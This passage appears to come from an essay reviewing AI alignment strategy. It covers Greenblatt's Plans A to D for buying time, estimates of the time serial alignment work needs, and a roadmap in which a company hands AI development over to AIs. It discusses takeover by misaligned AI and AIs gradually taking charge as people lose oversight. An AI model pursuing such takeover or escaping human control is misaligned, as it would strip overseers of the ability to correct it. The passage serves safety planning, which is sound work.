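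Preparation makes sense whether the usable period lasts three months or three years, because a team that already has good tools and well-specified problems can begin at once. It is especially valuable if the period is short. But many tools for automating safety research would also work for capabilities research. The ten-area forecast notes this risk but predicts that safety will gain more. A larger gain for safety is not enough by Soares's reasoning, because a tool that brings AGI closer takes away time that the slowest part of alignment may need.

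This objection is stronger against inventing better agents than against using the ones that companies already sell, because capabilities researchers at those companies will use those agents whatever safety researchers do. A collection of planted flaws for testing safety research would also probably do little to bring AGI closer.

### Buying time

The most direct way to give alignment more time is to slow capabilities down. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts the possibilities by how much political will they require. In Plan A, strong international cooperation provides about 10 years for safety work. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, a leading company uses its lead of two to nine months. In Plan D, there is no such lead to use, and a small team works with limited computing power at a company that mostly ignores the problem.

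The plans differ greatly in how much sequential work they allow. The table shows how long one of Soares's 25-year pieces would take at 50 times human speed, depending on how much of it nobody can speed up:

| Share that can't go faster | Time needed | Least demanding plan with enough time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | Plan C |
| 1% | 9 months | Plan C, with the longest lead |
| 10% | Almost 3 years | Plan B, with the longest delay |
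| 50% | 12 years and 9 months | None |

These figures assume that suitable AIs exist and are safe to use from the first day. The table also covers only one piece of work, so it would be too optimistic if the four pieces had to be done one after another. Still, it shows that a few months could be enough if alignment mostly requires thinking, and that even a decade might not be if it requires a long chain of slow experiments.

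The AI Futures Project has worked out Plan C in more detail. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises the group's rough draft, which is for a responsible company with a lead of 1 to 12 months. The company would keep improving its AIs until they could automate both AI research and safety research. It would then stop scaling, spend most of its lead making those AIs trustworthy and better at safety work, and hand over the management of further AI development to them. It would need to save some of the lead so that the AIs had time to align their successors.

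This timing is a compromise. If the company paused earlier, the AIs would be less dangerous but would get less safety research done before rivals caught up. If it paused later, they would be more useful but harder to control. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* similarly argues that people should hand over to AIs only slightly more capable than the minimum needed to automate safety research and strategy.

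The draft describes a takeover by misaligned AI as arguably the most likely outcome of the plan, even with a responsible company in the lead, and predicts that real companies will act less reasonably. It says companies will probably scale too fast and never deliberately decide to hand over, so that AIs gradually take charge as people lose track of what they are doing.

People still disagree about how much time there would be without a slowdown. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt*, Patel and Greenblatt debated whether superintelligence would follow within about a year of human-level AI. Patel had long doubted this, expecting shortages of chips and expert human data to hold AI back. In the discussion of *The Problem*, one participant thought three years with human-level AI would make an AI takeover about a third as likely, because people could study those AIs and use them for research.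 Another replied that people would still have to succeed on the first critical try.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a version of Plan A in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, their agreement bans rapid intelligence explosions driven by automated AI research. It also requires the largest training centres to publish their methods, including their alignment techniques, so that safety researchers everywhere can learn from the most advanced systems.

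A delay of this length would make alignment much less dependent on extremely fast AI. If AI made even the sequential work 2.5 times as fast, researchers could finish 25 years of it in ten, and people would have far more time to check results along the way.
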